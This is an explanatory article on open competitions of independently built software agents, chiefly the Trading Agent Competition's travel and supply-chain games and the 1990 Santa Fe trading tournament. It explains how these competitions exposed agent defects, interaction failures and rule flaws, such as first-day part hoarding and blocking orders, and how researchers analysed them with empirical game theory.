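# Open competitions of independently built agents as a way to find failures in multi-agent AI systems

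## What is an open agent competition, and why might it expose failures?

In an open agent competition, outside teams each build an agent and submit it to a shared simulator. An agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions towards a goal. Some agents follow hand-written rules, others learn by trial and error, and some run on language models. The simulator is a software world with fixed rules and scoring, such as a simulated market or a card game. Anyone who meets the entry rules may take part, so the organisers do not choose which agents will interact. The team is the entrant, its agent is the entry, and all the entries together are the field.

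Researchers have held open agent competitions for more than twenty-five years, mostly to compare methods and to draw colleagues to a common problem. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition began in 2010 with 7 participants and drew 142 researchers in 42 teams in 2025 (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2026, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*). These competitions could also serve as safety tests. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, although those systems will soon deal with one another. Internal testing, in which designers choose the agents and scenarios, may therefore miss what happens when their agents meet other people's.

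### One entry, from the rules to the logs

ATTac-2000 won the first Trading Agent Competition, which a group of academics organised in the summer of 2000. In *ATTac-2000*, Stone, Littman and colleagues (2011) describe how their agent competed. Under the published rules, eight agents played in each game. Each acted as a travel agent for eight clients who wanted to visit Boston within the same five days, and had fifteen minutes to bid in 28 auctions for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets.

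The scoring formula was public too. A client with a complete trip earned the agent 1,000 points, minus 100 for each day the arrival or departure was off from the client's preferred dates, plus bonuses for the better hotel and for tickets the client valued. In one game of the finals, a client wanted to arrive on day 4 and leave on day 5. ATTac-2000 brought that client in on day 3, losing 100 points, and added theatre and baseball tickets worth 177 and 157, for a total of 1,234. An agent's score was the total for its eight clients minus everything it had spent.

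After practice games, 22 entries played about 80 games each in a week-long preliminary round. The agents connected over the internet to a server at the University of Michigan. During a game they saw only the asking prices, but afterwards the teams could study a record of every transaction, and they kept rewriting their agents in response to what rivals had done. The best twelve went on to the semi-finals and finals, where each agent played thirteen games. ATTac-2000 averaged 3,398 points and the runner-up 3,283. That is a small margin over so few games, and Stone and colleagues accept that the event was not a controlled test. What went wrong along the way is more informative than the final ranking.

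### Three kinds of failure

An *agent defect* is a failure of one agent, such as a crash or a harmful action it was told not to take. For example, the agent ATTac-2000 began its final round of buying when 50 seconds remained. If the server was slow, the agent ran out of time and either bought no flights or bought flights and then missed the hotel bids. Largely for this reason, it scored below 1,000 points in 12 of its 88 preliminary games, and below zero in 7 of those 12. The team then made the agent time its own bidding and change its behavior accordingly.

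An *interaction failure* is a bad outcome that several agents produce together. In one competition's hotel auctions, the sixteen highest bids for a type of room on a given night won, and each winner paid the sixteenth-highest bid. In the preliminary round, a few agents bid around $1,000 a room, always won, and paid far less because the sixteenth bid was low. Most of the other teams copied them. Once an auction drew sixteen such bids, the price rose sharply, and many agents finished with negative scores. None of them had malfunctioned, and bidding high was a sound choice as long as few agents did it.

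A *rule flaw* is a property of the simulator or its scoring that rewards behaviour the designers did not want. In the 2000 game, flight prices moved at random and were equally likely to rise or fall, so an agent lost nothing on average by waiting until the last moment to buy. The organisers changed how prices moved for 2001.

It can be hard to tell an interaction failure from a flaw in the rules. The spike in room prices, for example, can be blamed on the bidders or on the auction. Each night's room was sold separately, and missing one night made the whole trip worthless, so an agent that already held the flights had a reason to bid the full value of the trip on every room. An auction that accepted bids for a set of rooms would have removed that reason.

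Hammond and colleagues further sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. They use the term broadly, for any mixed-motive situation (one where interests partly agree and partly clash) whose outcome could be improved for some agent without making another worse off. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when sellers keep prices high together. The hotel spike looks like conflict from the bidders' side, since they would all have gained if everyone had bid less. If they had agreed to bid less, a real hotelier would have had grounds to complain of collusion.

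### Three formats

In the oldest format, the entries play each other. The Trading Agent Competition used this format, as did a supply-chain game in the same series. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) describes that game as a contest among small simulated manufacturers for both supplies and customers. The 2025 negotiation contest ran round-robin matches across randomised scenarios, and its organisers published the code of every agent. The format exposes each entry to strategies that nobody planned, but the result depends heavily on which agents enter.

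Organisers can instead place each entry among agents of their own, a *background population* that entrants often cannot inspect beforehand. Every entry then faces the same agents, which makes scores easier to compare, and the organisers can include partners or opponents that no entrant would have thought to submit. How much the format can reveal depends on how well the organisers choose these agents. The MOASEI competition of 2025, in which agents fought simulated wildfires or defended computer networks, had a closely related format. Patino, Redder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* that teams received documentation, example settings and simple baseline agents, and could ask questions at two online office hours. The organisers then ran each submission 256 times across three configurations that they had kept back.

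In the last format, developers supply the agents and participants attack them, for instance by writing messages meant to make an agent break its instructions. This is a form of *red-teaming* that is open to outsiders. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. Because entrants submit attacks rather than agents, such contests mostly reveal agent defects.

### Why an agent can pass its own test and fail with strangers

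Much of the case for competitions depends on a concept from game theory, the *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Developers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent plays with copies of itself and both sides improve together. If this process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff whatever the opponent does. Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. Games with shared interests offer no such guarantee, because they can have many equilibria, and strategies from different equilibria may not work together.

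Suppose two teams, A and B, each use self-play to train an agent for a two-player game. Each player picks left or right without seeing the other's choice, and the pair scores 10 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. Team A's agent learns to pick left, and Team B's learns to pick right. Each agent scores 10 when tested with a copy of itself, and neither player in that test could do better by switching alone, so both teams have found a Nash equilibrium. But when A's agent plays with B's, they score 0. More testing with copies would not have revealed this failure, because it happens only when the two teams' agents play together.

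*Cross-play*, in which agents that were built or trained separately play together, does show it. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula for a two-player game, which pairs A's first player with B's second, then B's first with A's second, and averages the two scores. In this example the cross-play average is ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 and the self-play average is 10. The gap of 10 measures how much the agents rely on conventions that only their own side shares.

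Self-play can even train agents to make choices that often fail with unfamiliar partners. Hu and colleagues describe a game with ten levers, in which two strangers score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play trains agents to pull one of the nine because it is worth more, but two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. If both instead pull the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they score 0.9 every time.

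The same thing happens in games that people play. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, players see each other's cards but not their own, so they must give each other hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by one self-play method, varying only the design of the neural network and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one bad pairing, an agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card in hand, but the partner took it as a signal to play the second.

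Hammond and colleagues simulated a driving version of this problem. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, to pull right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull left under an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The researchers deliberately trained the copies to clash, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but are little evidence of how often it would occur. They also expect miscoordination to ease as agents become better at communicating, except when communication takes too much time or too many resources.

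Matches between copies of the same agent do reveal some failures that don't appear when different agents compete. Stone and colleagues note that eight copies of ATTac-2000 would all bid for the same hotel rooms and end with large losses, which never happened in the tournament because only one copy was playing.

### The argument for competitions, and what it needs

Designers tend to test a system with agents that behave as they expect. Outsiders do not share those expectations, and wanting to win gives them a reason to look for weak points. The organisers of the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, held annually since 2005, designed a cow-herding game to require teamwork, because a lone agent would scatter the herd. According to Ahlbrecht, Dix and colleagues (2020), in *The Multi-Agent Programming Contest*, one team had each of its agents push a single cow, without any teamwork, and beat every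 other team. The organisers then changed the cows' behaviour so that the herd bunched together and shied away from agents more strongly.

Rivals can also bring out weaknesses in each other. In the 2019 contest, agents had to assemble blocks and deliver them to a goal zone. The winning team, from Liverpool, scored in every simulation except one, in which neither side scored. Its agents always delivered to a single zone, and in the scoreless simulation an opposing agent stood there and disabled each agent that came to deliver. Each time, the whole Liverpool team threw away its blocks and started exploring from scratch. Liverpool scored 180 and 210 in its two other simulations against the same opponent, so the weakness surfaced only when the two strategies happened to pick the same spot.

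Ketter and Symeonidis (2012), in *Competitive Benchmarking*, point out that real markets are proprietary, so the trading programs in them cannot be compared openly. A competition with published logs is one of the few places where outsiders can watch independently built trading programs interact.

The argument that open competitions expose failures depends on two things. The first is real *adversarial pressure*, meaning effort that participants put into making other agents, or the rules, fail. An entrant who submits a modest agent without trying to exploit the others will seldom find their weaknesses. Even the strongest attack in the field may fall well short of the best possible one. Game theorists call the amount that the best possible opponent could win against a strategy its *exploitability*. Low turnout also limits the pressure. Eleven teams registered for MOASEI, but only four submitted,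 and none entered its ride-sharing track, so no outsiders tested that simulator.

The entries must also really differ. Suppose teams A and B had both started from the same sample code, and it had made both their agents choose left. The agents would have scored 10 together and exposed nothing, though a third team's agent could still have picked right. Publishing every entry, as the negotiation contest does, lets others trace what went wrong, but it also lets next year's entrants start from the same few programs.

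Developers can test for this problem themselves only if chance decides the convention. In that case, Team A could have used cross-play, training its agent several times from different random starting points and pairing the results. If each run is equally likely to settle on left or right, two runs will fail to reveal the problem half the time, and five runs will fail one time in sixteen. But if A's code breaks ties by taking the first option on its list, and left is listed first, every run will settle on left, and the problem will show up only when A's agent is paired with one that somebody else built.

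Wolski and colleagues tested how much such differences in code matter. They say the ideal test would have independent parties write each version, but that this is too expensive, so they varied the code details themselves and kept the eleven versions that played competently. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, which is not a meaningful difference. The result comes from a single game and a single training method, Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues developed to train agents to do without arbitrary conventions. One group of researchers also chose all the variations, whereas entrants in an open competition may not even use the same method.

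In-house tournaments can include different kinds of agent, not just copies of one, and can find faults without outside entrants. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament among nine kinds of negotiating agent, apparently all built by the researchers. An agent that had trained only on one-to-one negotiations stopped finding deals once rivals competed with it for scarce demand. A version that had trained against rivals avoided that collapse, but then failed because the input values it received in use did not match those from its training.

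## What did the supply-chain trading competitions of 2003 and 2004 expose?

In 2003 the Trading Agent Competition added a game in which agents run rival computer manufacturers. During the first season, most of the strong entries began ordering enormous quantities of parts on the first day. This paid off for any one agent but could leave everyone with losses when they all did it. The organisers changed the rules for 2004, but first-day orders rose. The case is unusually well documented because a University of Michigan team, which entered an agent called Deep Maize in both years, used the simulator after each tournament to test explanations for the results.

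### The game and its price formula

*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, is the Michigan team's account of the first year of the competition. Six agents play each game, and each runs a factory that assembles PCs. An agent buys parts from eight simulated suppliers, builds up to 16 models of PC, and sells them to simulated customers. A game lasts 220 simulated days, and agents have 15 seconds to make each day's decisions. The agent with the highest profit wins, and leftover parts and unsold PCs are worth nothing.

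An agent buys parts by sending requests that state a quantity and a delivery date, up to ten a day to each supplier. The supplier replies the next day with a price and reserves the production it would need while the agent decides. If it cannot meet a request in full, it offers a smaller quantity on the requested date, the whole quantity later, or both. When several agents send requests on the same day, the supplier repeatedly picks an agent at random and handles that agent's top-priority remaining request, until no requests are left.

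The average number of customer requests for PCs starts anywhere between 80 and 320 a day and drifts from there, so demand can stay high or low throughout a game. Customers buy from the lowest bidder, up to a price limit between 75% and 125% of the combined base price of the PC's parts.

The trouble came from the formula that set the price of parts. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give it for an order that an agent places today for delivery in *i* days:

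price = *b* × (1 − 0.5 × *κ* / 500*i*)

Here *b* is the part's base price, which the rules fix. A supplier normally makes 500 units of each part a day, so 500*i* is its normal output between now and the delivery date, and *κ* is how much of that output it has not yet promised.

Suppose an agent orders a part with a base price of $100 for delivery in 30 days, when normal output is 15,000 units. If other agents have already booked 9,000 units, 6,000 are free and the price is 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = $80. If the supplier has promised all 15,000, the price is $100. On day 0, the first day, nobody has booked anything, so all 15,000 units are free and the price is 100 × (1 − 0.5) = $50.

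On day 0, every part costs half its base price for every delivery date, and the price can never go lower. Every customer is willing to pay at least 75% of the base price, so an agent that buys at 50% should make money unless the market is badly oversupplied.

### How huge first-day orders spread

An agent that buys most of its parts on day 0 gets them cheaply and pushes up the price for everyone who buys later, but it commits itself before it knows how many PCs customers will want. If demand turns out low, it will sell PCs at almost any price to recover some of what it spent on parts. When all six agents have done this, they flood the market and can all lose money. Large orders also fill the suppliers' schedules unevenly, so an agent may wait months for the one part it needs to finish its PCs.

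The Michigan team saw the incentive when it read the rules, but decided to treat day 0 like any other day in the preliminary rounds, partly to avoid giving rivals the idea. The team also disliked early buying because it had designed Deep Maize to forecast demand and adjust its purchases during the game, which would help little if the important purchases were made on the first day.

Rival teams still worked out the strategy of ordering heavily at the start of the game. Twenty agents took part in the 2003 tournament, which began with a qualifying round in June. In its first qualifying game, TacTex, from the University of Texas, asked each supplier for 8,000 units of each part, or 16 days' production. Jackaroo, from the University of Western Sydney, placed large orders over the first seven days. In July, more of the leading teams began to order very large quantities on day 0 and very little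 afterwards. By the second of the two July rounds, most agents were doing this, including all nine that finished ahead of Deep Maize.

The Michigan researchers compiled a file on each rival's day-0 orders from the game logs, which the organisers published after every game. They concluded that the competing agents were heading towards a stable outcome in which nearly all of them bought early and lost money.

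### The blocking order

The team responded with an order it did not expect suppliers to fill. On day 0, Deep Maize would ask every supplier for 85,000 units of each part by day 30. That was 170 days of production, and because negotiation and shipping took two days, a supplier could deliver at most 14,000 units in time. The supplier would therefore offer either 14,000 units on day 30 or the full order around day 172, and would reserve production for both offers until Deep Maize replied. Agents whose requests the supplier processed later that day would find almost nothing available for the next 172 days. The next day, Deep Maize would accept the 14,000 units at a low price and reject the full order.

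The plan had weak points. Suppliers dealt with agents in a random sequence, so Deep Maize could block only requests that came up after its own. The designers had also foreseen such orders and discussed them at length while writing the rules. To deter them, they made suppliers give lower priority in future to agents that refused offers. The Michigan team judged that this penalty would do little harm, because its rivals focused so heavily on day 0 that priority on later days would hardly matter.

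The semifinals and finals took place in Acapulco in August 2003. In the first semifinal, Deep Maize withheld its blocking order and placed moderately large day-0 orders. It came fourth of nine in its heat and advanced. Overnight, the team enabled the blocking order, which it had never tried against other entrants' agents. About halfway through the first game the next day, someone wrote in the competition's chatroom, "why we can't get hard disks?"

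In the heat with Deep Maize, agents averaged a profit of $7.02M per game. In the parallel heat, which had no blocking agent, they averaged a loss of $17.51M, and all six lost money on average. On the first day, before any customer had placed an order, the agents together ordered an average of 27,377 units of each part from each supplier in the heat with blocking, and 70,744 in the heat without. The larger figure is nearly two-thirds of a supplier's normal output for the whole game, which is 110,000 units.

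The comparison is less clean than these averages suggest. The two heats contained different agents, and the one with Deep Maize included the three best performers from one of the previous day's heats. It had only eight usable games, and the other had nine. The $7.02M figure also excludes a game in which Harvard's agent had connection trouble and lost $364M. Dropping a game spoiled by a network fault was reasonable, but with it included the published averages come to only about $0.2M per agent. When Estelle and colleagues pooled the semifinal and final games, they found an average profit of $3.97M with blocking and an average loss of $4.02M without it, a difference they call only marginally significant. The first semifinal gives some support to the blocking explanation. Deep Maize was not yet blocking then, and its heat was the less profitable of the two, so its mere presence does not seem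 to explain the later gain.

RedAgent, from McGill University, won the final with an average profit of $11.61M, and Deep Maize came second with $9.47M. RedAgent coped with the blocking because it spread out its purchases. In the final it bought 41% of its parts on day 0, 20% over the next two days and the rest later. WhiteBear, from Cornell, bought only on day 0. It got about a fifth as many parts as RedAgent and finished last of the six finalists, with an average loss of $3.45M. WhiteBear had no fallback when a large order failed, and this defect in a single agent was far easier to see once another agent started blocking.

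### Testing the explanation by simulation

Estelle and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of first-day buying from other differences between the tournament games. They used *empirical game-theoretic analysis*, in which researchers simulate chosen strategies against each other to estimate what each one earns, then compute which combinations are stable.

The team first had to choose which strategies to compare, because an agent in this game makes thousands of decisions and nobody could test every possible way of making them. They kept two versions of Deep Maize that differed only on day 0. The *aggressive* version asked every supplier for large quantities, while the *baseline* version bought as it would on any other day. All six agents face the same conditions, so only the number of aggressive agents matters, which leaves seven combinations, from no aggressive agents to six.

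The team then simulated at least 30 games for each combination. A game takes about an hour, so this set took more than 200 hours. The team ran a second set with a blocking agent in one of the six places.

Profits depended so much on demand that, in a sample of thirty games, a run of low-demand games could make a good strategy look bad. The researchers therefore simulated the demand process alone, generating 200,000 demand histories that would have taken 22.8 years to play out as full games. Demand averaged 196 customer requests a day. For each strategy, they fitted a straight line relating profit to demand and averaged it over the simulated histories, which gives the expected profit at average demand. Suppose a strategy lost $5M a game in a sample that averaged 176 requests a day, and each extra request was worth $0.1M. Its adjusted result would be −5 + 0.1 × (196 − 176) = −$3M. The same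 correction applied to the tournament games gave an average profit of $5.20M with blocking and a loss of $1.41M without.

Finally, the researchers looked for Nash equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no agent would earn more by switching alone. Without a blocking agent, they found one with fixed choices, made up of four aggressive agents and two baseline ones. They also found one in which all the agents choose at random by the same rule, and each is aggressive with probability 0.82. At that probability the two strategies earn the same on average, so no agent gains by favouring either.

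| Simulated result | No blocking agent | One blocking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Change in total profit for each extra aggressive agent | −$20.9M | No significant change |
| Probability of aggression when all agents follow the same rule | 0.82 | 0.03 or 0.99 (two equilibria) |
| Expected profit per agent at those probabilities | −$9.59M | $5.92M or $7.01M |
| Most an agent could gain by changing its day-0 choice | $10.6M | $0.97M |

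Each aggressive agent therefore lowers the average profit across all agents, itself included, by about $3.5M, yet agents choose to be aggressive more than 80% of the time. This is an interaction failure, since no agent malfunctions and all of them would be better off with less early buying. It is also a flaw in the rules, because the price formula directly creates the incentive. Estelle and colleagues note that people involved with the game generally came to regard the formula as a design mistake.

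Blocking works because it makes a rival's choice of whether to order aggressively almost irrelevant. An agent that orders aggressively against a blocker usually gets little, so it does little harm and buys the rest of its parts later, when it knows more about demand. When the researchers let agents choose blocking as a third strategy, four of the 28 possible combinations of strategies were stable, and each included one to three blocking agents. In an equilibrium where agents chose their strategies at random, they blocked with probability 0.58. A field of well-informed entrants would probably have produced a blocker eventually.

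These equilibria are stable only against the alternatives that the team tested. All the simulated agents were versions of Deep Maize, so the figures leave out rivals such as RedAgent that spread their buying in other ways. The straight-line correction for demand also introduces some bias. The simulations are still better evidence than the tournament because they change one choice and hold everything else constant. In the simulations, a fifth agent gained nothing by becoming aggressive once four already were, although the researchers had expected aggression to become more attractive as more agents adopted it.

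Researchers have since applied the method beyond this game. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) cites work on advertising auctions, real-time payments and the removal of space debris.

### Why the 2004 repair failed

For 2004 the organisers changed the suppliers' price formula and split the customer market into segments. They also began to charge for storing parts, which should have discouraged agents from buying months of supplies at once. Day-0 orders stayed very high in the qualifying round, so the organisers raised storage costs fivefold for the remaining rounds. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman report in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that day-0 orders still rose by 14% from 2003 to 2004, counting only games without blocking.

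The Michigan researchers wanted to know whether the organisers had chosen the wrong storage cost or whether no storage cost would have worked. They treated the problem as a two-stage game. The designer first sets a rule, here the storage cost *θ*, then the agents see *θ* and settle into an equilibrium *s\**(*θ*). The designer should choose the *θ* that maximises *W*(*s\**(*θ*), *θ*), where *W* measures how well the outcome suits the designer. If a setting leads to several equilibria, a cautious designer judges it by the worst one. The researchers set *W* to 1 if total day-0 orders stayed below a chosen limit in every equilibrium, and to 0 otherwise. Using simulation to estimate the equilibria that each rule setting would produce is called *empirical mechanism design*.

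The researchers modified Deep Maize so that its normal day-0 order could be multiplied by 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 or 1.5, and let each of the six agents choose its own multiplier. They tried storage costs of 0%, 50%, 100%, 150% and 200% a year, where 100% was the average in the 2004 tournament. There were far too many combinations of multipliers to simulate them all, so for each storage cost they began with ten random combinations, then repeatedly took the one that looked most stable and tested what happened if an agent switched to a different multiplier. They counted a combination as nearly stable if no agent could gain more than $2.5M by any switch they had tried. As a check, they trained three statistical models on the first results and computed equilibria from those. The work took 2,670 games over six months and covered about a tenth of the possible combinations.

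Higher storage costs reduced early buying, but at the 2004 level, estimated day-0 orders were still between a third and a half of everything the suppliers could make in the whole game. Actual orders were slightly above the higher estimate. The entrants were therefore reasonable to ignore the new charge, since large day-0 orders remained roughly the best response to the rules.

The researchers then asked what storage cost would bring day-0 orders below about two-ninths of the suppliers' capacity, a level they still thought too high. Extending the trend gave an estimate of 320%. When they simulated that cost, agents still ordered about a third of capacity on the first day, hardly less than at 200%, and almost always lost money. The same researchers conclude in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman, 2006) that no reasonable setting would have been likely to work.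 One likely reason is that an agent can order on day 0 for delivery months later, so it gets the low price without having to store the parts for long.

That conclusion applies only to storage costs. The search could not rule out other equilibria among the combinations it skipped, and it varied only the size of one agent's first-day order. The researchers did not test different price formulas or different ways of sharing out the suppliers' production. The general method has also been used outside the competition, as in *Empirical Mechanism Design* (Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2020), which tested new ways to search for good rule settings on a simulated advertising exchange.

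### A new way to block

Deep Maize's 2003 trick no longer worked in 2004, because the new formula made the partial offers expensive. An agent that blocked its rivals now had to pay high prices or wait and buy later with a damaged reputation. In the 2004 final, an entry called FreeAgent limited the damage by blocking only motherboards, memory and disks. On the same day, it placed real orders for processors, which account for about half the cost of a PC's parts. It later paid an average of 88% of base price for the other parts, while its rivals paid 61% to 71%, but it still won with an average profit of $10.28M over 14 games.

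The other finalists' results depended largely on what their agents did when their day-0 requests failed. Mr.UMBC and UMTac-04 repeated their large orders on day 1, when most of the suppliers' production was free again, and made $8.65M and $6.52M. Botticelli turned down every day-0 offer and then waited. Its parts arrived on day 160 on average, and it roughly broke even. SouthamptonSCM also reordered on day 1 but bought the wrong mixture of parts. It finished an average game with more than 57,000 unsold parts and a loss of $10.41M.

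Deep Maize finished fifth, with a loss of $5.12M. It had introduced blocking a year earlier, but now it was short of the parts that FreeAgent had blocked and had about 12,000 processors it could not use. Kiekintveld and his co-authors suggest that it was too selective about the prices it would pay for the missing parts, since FreeAgent bought them in a similar way, paid much more, and won. The team could have found this weakness in internal testing by running Deep Maize against the 2004 form of its own blocking strategy. The published account does not show whether the team did so.

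Others thought the designers were adjusting the wrong thing. Zhang (2005), in *Negotiation Mechanism for TAC SCM Component Market*, argues that the component market was "not a market at all" in the economic sense. Suppliers did not make more of a part when demand for it rose, so one agent could corner the supply. They also promised deliveries based on normal output, but their actual output varied, so they often delivered late. In his alternative, agents bargain with suppliers, who produce more when prices are high and promise only what they are certain they can make. He supports the proposal with a mathematical analysis and a working server, a weaker test than entrants had given the official rules.

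After the 2004 competition, the organisers made deeper changes. *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* (Collins, Ketter and Sadeh, 2010) describes a revised game in which suppliers hold back about half their future production, making it hard for one agent to buy up the supply. Suppliers also require a 10% down payment, and agents that request far more than they order pay higher prices and get fewer parts.

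Collins and colleagues write that the many games played by entries from 75 teams suggest that nobody can now manipulate the game enough to defeat its purpose. All three had a stake in that conclusion, because Sadeh had conceived the game, Collins had led the revision, and all of them had entered agents. But entrants had good reason to look for another such exploit, and it would have shown up in the results. Milder manipulation continued. For example, agents could see only the highest and lowest prices at which PCs had sold, so an agent could mislead its rivals about the market by making a few offers at very low prices.

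### What did the competition add?

People had predicted much of this before the first game, and a careful reading of the rules was enough to show that day 0 was a weak point. McMillen (2003) observed from the rules alone that an agent could monopolise a part by placing "an extremely large order on the first day of the game", if it was lucky in the order in which suppliers read requests. His thesis, *Toward the Development of an Intelligent Agent*, is dated 9 May 2003, more than five weeks before the qualifying round. The Michigan team had also spotted the price incentive, and the designers had anticipated blocking.

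The readers were wrong about what would follow from it. McMillen expected an agent that cornered a part to win every order for PCs that needed it, and thought cornering a whole class of parts could stop everyone else from making PCs. Instead, Deep Maize came second and its rivals' profits rose. The designers thought a loss of priority would deter blocking, but it did not. In 2004 they thought storage costs would deter early buying, but the qualifying round showed within two weeks that they did not. Nobody seems to have known beforehand how large the orders would become, or how many agents would have no fallback when their orders failed.

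The designers could probably have found the incentive to buy early in their own simulations. Estelle and colleagues demonstrated it using only versions of one agent, and a few hundred hours of simulation before the launch would have been feasible. But those simulations worked because the researchers already knew what to vary. They chose to study day-0 orders after reading the rules and watching a field of independent teams converge on them, and they added blocking because they had used it themselves. Varying only the size of day-0 orders can't represent a strategy like FreeAgent's, which blocked the cheap parts while buying the expensive ones.

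Estelle and colleagues list four advantages of studying strategy in a competition. Someone other than the investigator designs the game, which removes one source of bias. Nobody controls who enters, so the agents may behave in unexpected ways, alone or together. The games can be too complicated to solve on paper. Researchers can also rerun the simulator under controlled conditions because it is exactly specified. A company's private simulator would have the last two advantages as well. Only outside entrants supply the unexpected behaviour. The first advantage does not protect the designers from their own bias, and in this case the flaw was in the game they had designed.

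The main stated limitation is that the results may not generalise beyond this game. The failure came from one formula that made parts cheapest when nobody had ordered any, and from all the agents starting at the same moment with no stock.

A tournament also covers only a small part of its game. Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman point out in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game* that its results come from one particular sequence of agent combinations. When they ran the 2005 entries against each other in further simulations, they found interactions that the tournament had not shown. To run these simulations, they needed the agents that other teams had built.

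## What have other trading, pricing and negotiation competitions exposed?

In the supply-chain game, huge first-day orders were profitable when few agents placed them, but almost everyone lost money once most agents did. The strategies that won two other trading competitions, in 1990 and 2001, had the same weakness. Neither did visible harm in the competition it won, and the harm appeared only when researchers filled a market with copies of the winning strategy.

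### The Santa Fe tournament of 1990

In March 1990 the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, began a series of tournaments in which computer programs traded with one another. Researchers from several fields and from industry sent in programs, and the organisers divided $10,000 in proportion to trading profits. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compared the 30 programs that took part in 1990 and 1991.

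The programs met in a *double auction*, where buyers call out bids and sellers call out asking prices. Each program was given its own limit but not the others'. The limit was the most a unit was worth to it as a buyer or the least it could accept as a seller. At any moment, only the programs with the highest bid and the lowest asking price could trade, and either could accept the other's offer.

Economists judge such a market by its *efficiency*, which is the traders' total profit as a percentage of what it would be if everyone traded at the price that balances supply and demand. Suppose two buyers value a unit at $10 and $8, and three sellers can supply one for $3, $5 and $7. At a price of $6.50, both buyers buy and the two cheaper sellers sell, for a total profit of $10. If only the $10 buyer and the $3 seller trade before time runs out, total profit is $7 and efficiency is 70%. If the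 $7 seller sells to the $10 buyer and the $3 seller sells to the $8 buyer, total profit is $3 + $5 = $8 and efficiency is 80%. So a market can lose efficiency because trades fail to happen, or because a trader who would not trade at the balancing price takes the place of one who would.

Most entrants wrote simple rules of thumb based on their intuition about markets. The winner, entered by Todd Kaplan, was one of these, and it beat programs that forecast prices statistically, calculated optimal offers or learned from experience (Miller, Palmer and Rust, 1992). Kaplan's program waited while others made offers until the highest bid and the lowest asking price were close together. It would then, in the organisers' words, "jump in and steal the deal". The runner-up used a very similar strategy.

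The market as a whole appeared to work well. Miller and colleagues found that prices typically settled near the level that balances supply and demand, and that the market was nearly 100% efficient. But *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* puts overall efficiency somewhat below that of laboratory markets with human traders, and at around 97% once the worst programs were removed.

An efficiency of 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because programs that make random offers can do about as well. The same survey describes experiments by the economists Gode and Sunder in which such programs avoided only offers that would lose them money. Efficiency in five markets ranged from 97.1% to 99.9%. The markets differed from those at Santa Fe, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the auction rules produce most of the efficiency and that clever traders add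 little. Clever traders can also reduce efficiency, because a skilled program with a poor limit has a better chance of winning a deal from a naive one, like the $7 seller in the example.

### What happened when most traders waited

A tournament in which each team enters one program shows how a strategy does when it is rare. To see what would happen if traders copied the most profitable programs, Rust and his colleagues ran further simulations in which profitable strategies became more common over time and unprofitable ones died out.

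Kaplan's program did better than the others when the market held roughly equal numbers of each type, so its share grew. By the time it was in the majority, overall efficiency had fallen, and the market went into a cycle of ups and downs. This probably happened because the strategy needed other traders to make the offers that narrow the gap between bid and ask in order to profit. As those traders disappeared, the remaining programs were mostly waiting for a price that few of them would propose, and trades came late or not at all.

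The low efficiency was an interaction failure, since each program did exactly what its author intended. The organisers described the simple rule as robust because it performed well in markets with many different conditions of supply and demand, but it was not robust to a change in the other traders.

Later work confirmed that the ranking depended on which strategies were competing. The survey reports that Tesauro and Das put single agents of one type into markets full of another, and also split markets evenly between two types. Two newer strategies, ZIP and GD, did better than Kaplan's in these tests, even when the researchers varied the market rules. A ZIP trader raises or lowers its profit margin in response to recent offers. A GD trader estimates from recent trades how likely each price is to be accepted, then picks the price with the highest expected profit.

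Walsh and colleagues, also described in the survey, studied markets that mixed all three strategies. They estimated each strategy's average profit in different mixes and assumed that traders gradually move to whatever is earning more. They found four mixes where this movement stopped. Two were unstable, so a small disturbance would push the market towards one of the others. When they shifted a small part of the other two strategies' profits to GD, GD took over from most starting points. A modest improvement to one program could therefore change which strategy dominates, and a single tournament with one starting mix would not have shown this.

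### Waiting for the last minute in the travel game

The rules of the 2000 travel game also rewarded waiting. Delaying flight purchases cost nothing on average and gave an agent better information about hotels. Hotel prices could only go up, so the asking price became a better guide to the final price as the game went on.

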